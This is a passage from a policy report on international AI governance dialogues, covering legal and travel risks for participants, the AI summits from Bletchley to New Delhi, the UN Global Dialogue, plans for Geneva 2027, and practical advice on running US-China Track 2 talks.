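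American blacklists cover some of the Chinese groups that organisers would most like to invite. In 2025 Washington added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, along with Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines. American exporters need a licence to supply listed organisations with goods, software or technology that the rules cover. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but cautious lawyers may advise against it. After Washington added Huawei to the list in May 2019, the IEEE, a large association of engineers, stopped the company's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department explained that reviewing was allowed.

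Companies also face competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. If three AI developers agreed at a closed meeting not to train models above a certain size, a regulator could treat the deal as a cartel, and a safety motive might not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. Companies face less legal risk when they jointly ask a government to impose a limit, because American law protects petitions to government. They can usually discuss how to test a model, but should avoid discussing prices, customers and release dates.

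The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors have brought charges only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction, but politicians still use the act as a threat. In 2019 Trump said that John Kerry, a former secretary of state, should be prosecuted under it for his contacts with Iran.

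The less famous Foreign Agents Registration Act may matter more. It requires people to register if they do political work in the United States at the request of a foreign government, party or organisation. An American who comes home from a dialogue and recommends an incident hotline because he thinks it is a good idea does not have to register, but he might have to if his Chinese hosts had asked him to lobby for it.

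Chinese participants face broader and vaguer rules. China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets. A researcher cannot easily tell in advance whether the law covers a remark about a company's computing power.

### Travel bans and arrests

Travel restrictions have already changed who can attend dialogues. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that Beijing has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the beginning of 2026. In September, officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, adds that the specialists need prior approval but are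 not completely banned from travelling, and that China already restricted key university researchers and nuclear scientists.

New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security". The authorities may also bar people who break the law abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore pointed out in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will not know how widely Beijing applies the rules until it has used them.

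The Chinese engineers with the most to contribute to a dialogue held abroad may need the state's permission to attend. Those who get it can still be honest, but their counterparts should assume that an official considered what they might say. A government that lets a senior DeepSeek engineer fly to Geneva also presumably wants something from the meeting.

The United States has kept scholars out as well. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that, over the previous year, the authorities had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese professors and policy experts because the FBI suspected them of links to Chinese intelligence. Some of them regularly took part in exchanges with American think tanks.

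Holding the meeting in China avoids the exit rules but exposes the visitors to the risk of arrest. In June 2026 Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American citizen who runs a research institute on Myanmar, on suspicion of espionage. He had travelled to Yunnan province at the Chinese government's invitation, according to ABC News' *China wrongfully detaining US citizen, State Department declares* (2026). Wu (2026), in *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China*, reports that he had gone there for a conference and had visited China several times before, and that his institute held regular exchanges with Chinese think tanks. On 20 August the State Department declared his detention wrongful, which Beijing disputes. By early December China had moved him to a criminal detention centre, according to the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026).

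Min Zin was not working on AI, and his history as a democracy activist in Myanmar may have made him a special case. The case of Youlin Chen, the other American ABC News mentions, may worry AI researchers more. China detained Chen, a seismologist from Boston, in November 2024 while he was visiting his family, and accused him of espionage over research he had done for the US government. Many of the Americans best qualified to discuss dangerous AI capabilities have also done work for the US government, by testing AI models.

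These arrests are the most serious documented harm to people in a similar position to dialogue participants, although neither man was attending an AI dialogue. The arrests have not stopped the meetings. Five days after the State Department's declaration about Min Zin, the American delegation attended the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. But its members were prominent business and foreign-policy figures whom China had good reason to treat well, and a young engineer from an AI company might feel less safe.

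## AI summits and the United Nations dialogue as hybrid forums

Large summits put their guests at less risk than closed workshops do, because governments invite them openly and nobody expects to hear secrets there. They also bring together heads of government, chief executives and researchers, which the organisers of a small dialogue could seldom do. Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The United Nations followed in July 2026 with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All five were hybrid dialogues, but their hosts gave non-state participants very different access to the rooms where governments agreed on texts.

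### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain kept the first AI summit small, inviting 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park. The guests included the United States and China, but also Chile, Kenya and Rwanda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a summit with two layers. On the first day, 1 November 2023, ministers from all 28 participants attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met and issued a further statement on testing advanced models.

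*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) lists some of the people who attended the closed final session: the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak; the US vice president, Kamala Harris; the leaders of Italy and the European Commission; heads of AI companies; and a few civil society groups, including the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank that Cuéllar then ran. The participants discussed which abilities make a model dangerous, how to check that countries behave as agreed, and how to engage other countries, including China.

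China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the Declaration, but it took no part in the leaders' session and did not join the statement on testing. It was therefore absent when the leaders discussed how far to trust other countries' promises, although many of them doubted China's promises most. Cuéllar credits China with signing a commitment to test models before release, which seems to confuse the Declaration with the statement on testing.

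Outsiders influenced the Bletchley summit mostly before it began. Cuéllar writes that Carnegie staff worked with the British government behind the scenes and argued for an international panel of experts, an AI institute and a commitment to test models before release. All three were among the summit's results. This looks like a clear case of transfer, although many other people were proposing the same things and Cuéllar was describing his own organisation's success.

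Cuéllar also thought that the relationships and trust built around the summit were arguably as important as its commitments. Many of the ministers, diplomats and executives were meeting for the first time, so they plausibly formed useful relationships. His claim about trust is less convincing because he was writing only a week later, before anyone had been in a position to exploit another country's restraint.

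South Korea and Britain jointly organised the second summit in May 2024. They invited the same 28 participants and kept the two layers, though the leaders met online. Companies produced the summit's most important text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so these non-state participants could affect the outcome without influencing a declaration. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments.

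### Paris and New Delhi

France planned its February 2025 summit for more than 90 countries and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. It also included outsiders in the preparations, through a steering committee with non-state members and working groups that met between summits. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that these bodies had uneven influence and note that access to the main summit was restricted. The four writers work for a coalition of technology companies, academics and human rights groups and for a research centre at a Delhi law school, both of which campaign for a larger civil society role.

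China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit and signed the final statement along with about 60 other governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

India went further than France by opening its summit of February 2026 to the general public. Beforehand, the government set up working groups, published their results, and accredited events run by other organisations. It put some civil society sessions on the main programme. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between what academics and campaigners discussed and what governments decided. They thought the summit's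 lasting image was of Modi holding hands with company chiefs, who were all men and mostly American.

More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China, which had not both signed an AI summit declaration since Bletchley. The declaration covers wider access to AI, national control over it and support for local innovation. Hickok and colleagues criticise it for neglecting human rights and for lacking any way to track its voluntary promises. Signing did not require the United States or China to give anything up, so it is poor evidence of trust between them.

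### The United Nations dialogue

Any UN member can attend the Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and nuclear command, two of the main subjects of the Track 2 talks between Americans and Chinese. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

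Attendance figures for the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 differ widely. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 non-state and international organisations. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the two co-chairs spoke just after the meeting of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Two other UN technology events took place in Geneva that week, which may have confused the counts. By any of these figures, the meeting involved several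 times as many countries as Bletchley.

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue as a whole. Its most unusual feature was the joint chairing of its four thematic sessions, on the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that one member state and one non-state representative would run each session. The UN asked states to offer a head of government, minister or similar figure, and asked other organisations for a senior representative. Under the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, each session would have a moderated panel, followed by remarks from governments and others who had signed up in advance.

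Joint chairing gave outsiders a formal part in running the discussion, but they could only watch the plenary reserved for governments. The draft also set aside three hours on the second afternoon for governments to talk with everyone else. The programme attached to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of that day, gives the first 90 minutes of this time to government statements and the other 90 to the mixed session. The co-chairs were still working through the previous day's list of speakers when they called on Germany's digital minister.

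The Dialogue did not end with a declaration. The co-chairs wrote a summary, which no government had to endorse. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
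- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to coordinate.

Few if any governments would object to any of this, but the list still helps in judging who influenced the summary. In the consultations beforehand, governments had put capacity-building first, while most other groups had put safety first. Two of the four areas are largely about capacity and none is mainly about safety, so the governments' preference seems to have prevailed.

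In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked for the summary to adopt a "precautionary approach" and call for bans or moratoriums on uses such as mass biometric surveillance. Neither request appears among the four areas. Human rights do, but the General Assembly had already put them on the agenda a year earlier, so the coalitions can claim little credit for their inclusion.

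The United States showed little interest in the UN dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) treats the country as absent, but Brookings records that it took part at the working level and that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, spoke. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that no Western country has joined. The two leading AI powers have therefore put little of their effort into the UN dialogue, the one forum that includes every country.

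### The legitimacy objection

Critics of the summits argue that a few governments and companies are making decisions that affect people they did not invite. If leaders and executives agree in private on which dangers are serious, they also decide which ones can wait. For example, a farmer whose well runs low because of a data centre has an obvious interest in AI policy but is not invited to a meeting about AI-designed viruses. In May 2026, Swiss officials planning the next summit joined an online workshop with more than 65 people from five regions. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) lists harms that participants thought earlier meetings had neglected, including biometric surveillance, the use of communities' data without their consent, and the energy and water that data centres consume.

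The critics think the presence of companies makes this worse, because it gives the firms under discussion direct access to leaders that the people harmed by their products don't have. In June 2026, for example, the G7 leaders discussed regulation with AI executives at a working lunch.

Inviting more people does not necessarily answer the objection. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly ask civil society groups to speak on panels but still leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

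The UN attracted similar complaints even though participation was open. The five coalitions praised the co-chairs but found few chances for governments and other participants to engage directly. They asked the organisers to define the role of each session's co-chairs more clearly and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. On the day after the Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records the participants' view that such forums had created places to talk but had not shown how outside input shapes results.

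The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at the Dialogue, called for processes that truly include non-state participants and told the UN to set an example in its own practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The critics' objection is strongest where governments are themselves a source of the harm. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens can hardly speak for them, so elections and diplomatic representation do not fully answer the objection. But a defender of the summits could ask whom the critics represent, since campaign groups are unelected and many of the governments at these meetings answer to voters. The groups that attend are also not a fair sample of those affected. Workshop participants said that visa refusals and travel costs keep out many of the organisations that know most about AI's effects in poorer countries.

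### The case for small groups

Velasco and colleagues reply that a smaller group of countries with advanced AI can agree on something concrete, while a universal meeting becomes complicated and loses focus. They add that poorer countries already have a place in the global institutions that deal with wider AI questions. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, so a small meeting about those systems can include everyone who controls one.

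When a single refusal is enough to remove a specific clause, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, the clause is less likely to be accepted in a larger forum. Suppose each government independently has a 98 percent chance of accepting it. The chance that all accept is about 80 percent for the 11 participants that issued the Bletchley statement on testing, 57 percent for all 28 participants at Bletchley, and 4 percent for the 163 countries at the UN. Governments often follow allies or regional groups, so the actual drop is less steep. But drafters who want everyone's agreement still have good reason to leave out any clause that a government might object to.

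Companies also have less reason to be candid in front of 3,000 people and a UN webcast, where they talk mostly about policy. For example, AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for government policies that would close gaps in infrastructure and skills and widen access to computing power and data. These requests are reasonable, but a diplomat could have learned them from companies' published material.

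The results of the five meetings fit the argument for small groups fairly well.

| Meeting | Governments, counting the EU | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Signed both texts | Signed the declaration only | Declaration on risks; a smaller group's statement on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | 28 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety commitments by sixteen companies |
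| Paris, 2025 | Over 90 expected | Refused to sign | Signed | General statement |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Over 90 signed | Signed | Signed | Voluntary declaration with no tracking |
| UN Dialogue, 2026 | 163 | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Co-chairs' summary |

The two small summits produced the most specific results. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. But the summits differed in more than size. A new American administration with little interest in safety talks took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and each host chose its own themes. Velasco and colleagues point out that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI, and later hosts might not.

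The G7 lunch shows that bringing the right people to a small meeting does not guarantee that they will agree on anything about the most capable systems. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were there. The G7 had updated its reporting framework for AI developers only a month earlier, but according to Brookings, the leaders' texts did not mention it.

Specific promises made at small summits are not always kept. Most of the companies at Seoul did not fully keep theirs, and a civil society group could establish this because the promises were public. Outsiders who have no say in a promise can still help to enforce it, so a host has a practical reason, besides fairness, to publish what participants agree in a closed session.

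The larger meetings did better by the critics' own standard. The New Delhi summit included more organisations from poorer countries than earlier summits had, and over half of the written suggestions to the UN came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. At a private discussion that Brookings hosted afterwards, more than one expert called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of developing countries to shape global AI policy, while others found it abstract. Aneja and Gupta conclude that it lacks the power to turn discussion into obligations, and that there was already plenty of discussion of these harms.

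Each side is right about a different task. Officials who need to learn how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon should meet in a small, closed group. Deciding which harms governments should regulate does not require the same secrecy, and people who suffer those harms have relevant evidence. Hosts often combine the two tasks, so leaders also set priorities in sessions that were closed for security reasons.

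None of the five meetings did much to build trust between the United States and China. The closed session at Bletchley excluded China, and the open meetings required neither country to accept a risk. The two governments agreed on their incident channel in September 2026 through bilateral negotiations rather than at a ninety-country summit. Participants in the Brookings discussion had doubted that the UN would achieve much that month unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific issue, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models. On this view, large forums are unlikely to create an understanding between the two powers but can extend an existing one to other countries.

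### Designing the next summit

Velasco and her colleagues wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, just before the Paris summit. It sets out the options for turning the improvised series of summits into a regular one. The 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, two Google DeepMind employees, and Chinese scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

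The memo uses "Track 1" and "Track 2" to mean two streams of subject matter within one summit, whereas most writing on diplomacy uses them to mean official and unofficial talks. Track 1 covers the governance of the most capable AI, for a core group of countries and the leading companies. Track 2 covers how AI can serve the public interest, for a wider group. Both streams would include officials. To avoid confusion, they appear below as the core stream and the public-interest stream.

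Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its plans so far partly follow the memo and partly depart from it.

| Decision | Options in the memo | The memo's choice | Geneva 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Bidding, with regions taking turns, settled two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered; announced 16 months ahead |
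| Secretariat | Host's own team; small lasting team plus host's staff; permanent independent body | Small lasting team plus host's staff | Swiss government team |
| Participants | Host decides; fixed membership; core members plus guests; everyone | Two streams with different members | Governments, international bodies, academics, business and civil society |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Several-year plan by successive hosts and a committee of core countries | Swiss government chose theme and priorities |
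| Frequency | Yearly with continuing work; roughly every six months; yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting | 16 months after New Delhi |

**Host.** Every way of choosing a host has drawbacks. A fixed rotation is predictable but may fall on a country that is not ready, bidding favours rich countries, and joint hosts can deadlock. Velasco and colleagues also prefer neutral venues, because a summit on advanced AI needs all the major AI powers to attend. Switzerland, the 2027 host, is more neutral than any earlier host except perhaps India. The series still has no settled procedure for choosing hosts. In February 2026 the Swiss president said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). In May, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest.

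A permanent secretariat would keep records and follow up on promises, but its location could cause distrust. The memo's example is the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China. A small team that stayed on from one summit to the next would avoid some of this distrust and still remember what the last host promised. The Swiss government has instead appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, to lead its preparations, with support from several ministries. Swiss officials told the May workshop that they were considering how to make the summit series more stable without duplicating the UN's work.

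**Participants.** The memo suggests 16 possible members for the core stream, on grounds such as AI capability, expert talent and regulation. They include both China and the United States, which would correct the main fault of the closed session at Bletchley. Six of the 16 are the EU and its member states, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if governments wanted to keep membership to themselves. Critics of the earlier summits would see this as formalizing what they objected to. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a selective group would lose legitimacy and offer the public-interest stream as compensation, but they would focus political declarations on the core stream.

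Switzerland has announced a single broad summit instead, which will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. To limit the influence of money, the Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that financial contributions will not affect the agenda or the political results. Companies may still influence the summit in other ways. The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes digital technology in Switzerland, writes in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that, as an official partner, it can "contribute directly to shaping" the summit. Civil society groups at the May workshop asked for a formal role in setting the agenda, but the government's August announcement did not mention one.

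The memo's central recommendation is to keep the series focused on the most capable AI systems, because no other international forum is devoted to them. Switzerland's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority allows for talks on frontier models but does not mention them specifically. "Trust" in the theme seems to mean the public's trust in AI rather than trust between states.

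The summits are getting further apart while AI progress speeds up. The gap between Bletchley and Seoul was six months, the next two were nine and twelve, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen. Velasco and colleagues wanted technical experts and ministers from the core countries to meet between yearly summits to review new evidence and check progress on earlier promises. As of August 2026, the Swiss plans include preparatory events but no such meeting. The Geneva summit may therefore have to deal with models that nobody had seen when its organisers chose the theme.

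The UN's second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. This time the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. They will therefore have to find wording that every government will accept, which their predecessors avoided by writing the summary themselves. More than 500 of the written submissions in 2026 asked for the process to continue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), but the General Assembly has not guaranteed a third meeting.

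Participants in the May workshop proposed an easier improvement that does not depend on any of these choices. They wanted a public register of every promise made at Geneva, with a named person or organisation responsible for each, a deadline, a review halfway to the next summit and some independent monitoring. Switzerland could set this up alone, and a closed session could use it too, as long as the participants published what they had promised. Governments that dislike being held to account would have a reason to promise less, but the remaining promises would be better evidence of what those governments were willing to do.

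## How to set up and run a hybrid dialogue

A university or think tank can bring twenty or thirty people from two rival states together twice a year, though it has little say over how a global summit works. The most detailed public advice on doing this for AI is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2023 guide, by Guest and colleagues. They found very little published work on AI safety dialogues, so they looked at three precedents: the Pugwash conferences, the 1975 Asilomar conference where biologists drew up safety guidelines for splicing DNA, and a series of workshops on AI governance that began in 2019 with participants from Eastern and Western countries. They also used two handbooks for organisers of Track 2 talks, one of them by Peter Jones. For the rest they relied on their own knowledge of AI governance, and they admitted to limited experience of dialogues like these.

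The advice is sensible, but nobody had tested it. The handbooks mainly concern violent conflicts, and 127 of the 139 participants at Asilomar came from the United States or allied countries. The guide covers only meetings without officials, so anyone who wants to involve officials needs additional guidance.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University offers the best later check. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), several participants explained how they had run it, speaking in January 2025 after 11 rounds. They were judging their own work, and their funder also spoke at the event, so their account is more reliable on what they did than on how well it worked.

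### Purpose and agenda

An organiser can aim to learn how the other side thinks, write a proposal that governments could use, or keep up contacts for a crisis. A broad aim is easier for both sides to accept, but after five years it may be impossible to tell whether they have achieved it. A narrow aim makes it clear whom to invite and when to stop, but it becomes useless if the governments lose interest in the subject.

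The Brookings-Tsinghua talks began with a broad aim. Chris Meserole, who helped launch them, said the founders wanted a channel of communication when people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. Tsinghua's security-studies centre, CISS, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, also held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the experts first sorted risks into categories, then discussed scenarios such as a military AI system misidentifying a civilian ship, and finally turned to confidence-building measures. But the measures they published are general, such as exchanging more information about incidents. An organiser who wants more specific measures probably has to decide at the start what the last meeting should produce.

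Xiao Qian of CISS thought it very important that the Chinese and American teams had the same objectives. An organiser can check this by asking each side to write down separately, in one sentence, what it wants the dialogue to produce. It is better to do this before arranging the meeting, in case one side writes "a definition of an AI incident" and the other writes "an end to chip controls".

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and seven co-authors, offers the most systematic help with choosing topics. It compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The researchers read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages about a particular risk or a way of governing AI. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed with important differences, and weak if the two countries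 mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently. Two researchers graded each topic separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; tests of models, including simulated attacks |
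| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Two countries can worry about the same risk but test for it differently. A Chinese state-linked institute included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what someone trying to make a weapon could already find online. Experts from the two countries could agree that chemical risks matter and not notice this difference until later.

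The study relies heavily on that order, which President Trump has since revoked, and it favours easy subjects. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), excluded topics that the two countries would consider too sensitive. The researchers concede that topics with common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

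They also matched topics to types of meeting. They would have official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies could discuss reliability, and industry groups could discuss how to label AI-generated content. They suggested newer ideas for Track 2, such as registering models above a certain size and using AI to test other AI.

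Jay Kimmel polled 13 experts on topics partly borrowed from this study and got a different ranking. He reports in ChinaTalk that the topics with the highest combined scores for value and feasibility were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The documents overlapped only moderately on dangerous capabilities, but these experts considered the subject among the most promising. Comparing documents is therefore more useful for predicting where a discussion will get stuck than for choosing what to discuss.

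Organisers may want to leave some subjects out. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings about the official talks, would exclude export controls, China's policy on downloadable models and Chinese access to American ones. Organisers would also avoid the topics that IAPS considers likely to leak.

### Participants

Guest and colleagues recommend choosing participants who can look beyond official positions, follow the rules of the meeting, and have good connections to the organisations the dialogue is meant to influence. They also suggest inviting people with different views of the other country. If all the participants favour cooperation, they will agree quickly, but officials at home may not take their agreement seriously. A few sceptics will slow the discussion but make its results more believable.

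Organisers of a series of meetings have to decide how many participants to replace between them. Newcomers bring expertise and contacts, but they don't know the other participants or the rules. If each team replaces a fifth of its members with newcomers, a pair of participants from opposite sides has a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of having met at the previous meeting. If each team replaces half, the chance falls to 25 percent.

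The 2023 guide did not specify the right balance. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue struck a good compromise by drawing consistent teams from larger pools of experts. Xiao said the Chinese pool had nearly 30 people and the American pool more than 20. Experts who miss a round can still contribute, and the Chinese group meets on its own between rounds. Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, joined through a working group on terminology, which let her learn about the project through a specific task.

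Guest and colleagues lean towards inviting people from other countries too, even if the main aim is to improve relations between the United States and China. Participants might then think less in terms of a contest between two powers, and critics at home would find it harder to accuse them of dealing with an adversary. But agreement becomes harder, and China might feel outnumbered, since India was the only one of the other eight countries in the top ten for AI research output that was not a clear American ally.

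Brookings and Tsinghua kept their dialogue bilateral. Meserole said that norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between two powers first and then spread, and he hoped the same would happen with AI. The dialogue's survival shows that a bilateral format can last, but it doesn't show that a wider one would have done worse. For a technical question that mainly concerns two states, it seems reasonable to keep the teams bilateral and look for a chair from outside both countries.

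### Money and place

Critics can use a dialogue's funding to discredit it. The Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funding from foundations that have no strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on the other country.

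Such funders are hard to find. The Minderoo Foundation, which pays for the Brookings dialogue, belongs to Andrew Forrest, an Australian who made his fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China. He traced the dialogue to a conversation with a senior leader, and at the 2025 event he urged the participants to adopt his slogan, "no harm to citizens". Brookings stressed its independence at the same event, and there is no sign that Forrest shaped the findings, but a hostile politician could use the connection to attack the dialogue. Using several funders and naming them all would reduce this risk. Money from an AI company would be worse, because AI companies have an interest in what the participants recommend.

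Three years of guaranteed funding is probably worth more to an organiser than a slightly larger one-year grant. A funder who expects a result every year might have cancelled the Brookings dialogue after one of the fruitless rounds that Ryan Hass described.

The guide recommends a comfortable, neutral venue that both sides can reach easily, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Strict neutrality seems less important than the guide implies. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met at least twice in Munich, even though Germany is an American ally. Meeting in either side's country saves one team the journey but gives the host symbolic control, and visitors to China may fear arrest.

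Getting to the venue has become harder since 2023. The guide mentions flights and visas, but leading Chinese AI specialists may now also need permission to leave China. An organiser should ask about this months ahead and have substitutes ready. Online meetings avoid the problem but are a poor way to start a dialogue. Brookings and Tsinghua moved online during the pandemic, and Meserole thought it helped greatly that the participants had already met in person.

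### Interpreters and glossaries

Many AI researchers in China speak good English, so an organiser can save money by holding the meeting in English. But this excludes some experts, and may leave others unable to follow a fast argument or make a subtle point. Consecutive interpretation, where the interpreter waits for each speaker to finish, takes up about half the meeting time. Simultaneous interpretation is faster but more expensive. Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages.

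They also recommend glossaries that explain how a term's meaning differs between languages. Later experience supports making glossaries, but with parallel definitions instead, like those the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions and warns that none of them is official. According to Xiao, the five main nuclear powers took ten years to agree on a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

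Even parallel definitions take time. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the twelfth round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them. But Dong said that work on terminology gave the two sides something to discuss when more substantive dialogue had become difficult.

A precise definition can also show that a proposal is bad. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a country's population or immediately make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. No AI incident has come close to this, so a promise to report "catastrophic" incidents would not yet have required any reports.

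### Running the sessions

According to Jones's handbook, a facilitator can help a discussion by supplying facts or ideas the participants lack, pointing out that two people are talking past each other, or commenting on how the meeting itself is going. In one of Jones's meetings, each group thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to make the first move. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. When a whole group is stuck, a smaller group whose members have something in common may do better. Jones suggests that submariners from India and Pakistan might agree on something their colleagues could not.

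The Brookings-Tsinghua participants added two techniques that the 2023 guide does not describe. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on agreed subjects. Meserole thought the most useful memos dealt with how AI systems fail. If the Americans believe that the Chinese military does not understand these failures and will rush its systems into service, they have a reason to rush as well. Memos that showed both teams understood the dangers weakened the argument for rushing, at least among their readers.

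The other technique was to use scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote hypothetical accidents so that even she could not tell which country was which. When the participants met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and she learned from what each chose to worry about. An expert talking about an unnamed country does not have to defend their own government or admit to a weakness. But what people consider sensible for an imaginary state may be a poor guide to what their own government would do.

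Meserole also gave credit to dinners and conversations between sessions, and both the guide and the history of Pugwash support his view. These cost little, and a programme that fills every hour with presentations loses more than it gains by leaving no time for them.

### Remarks, names and summaries

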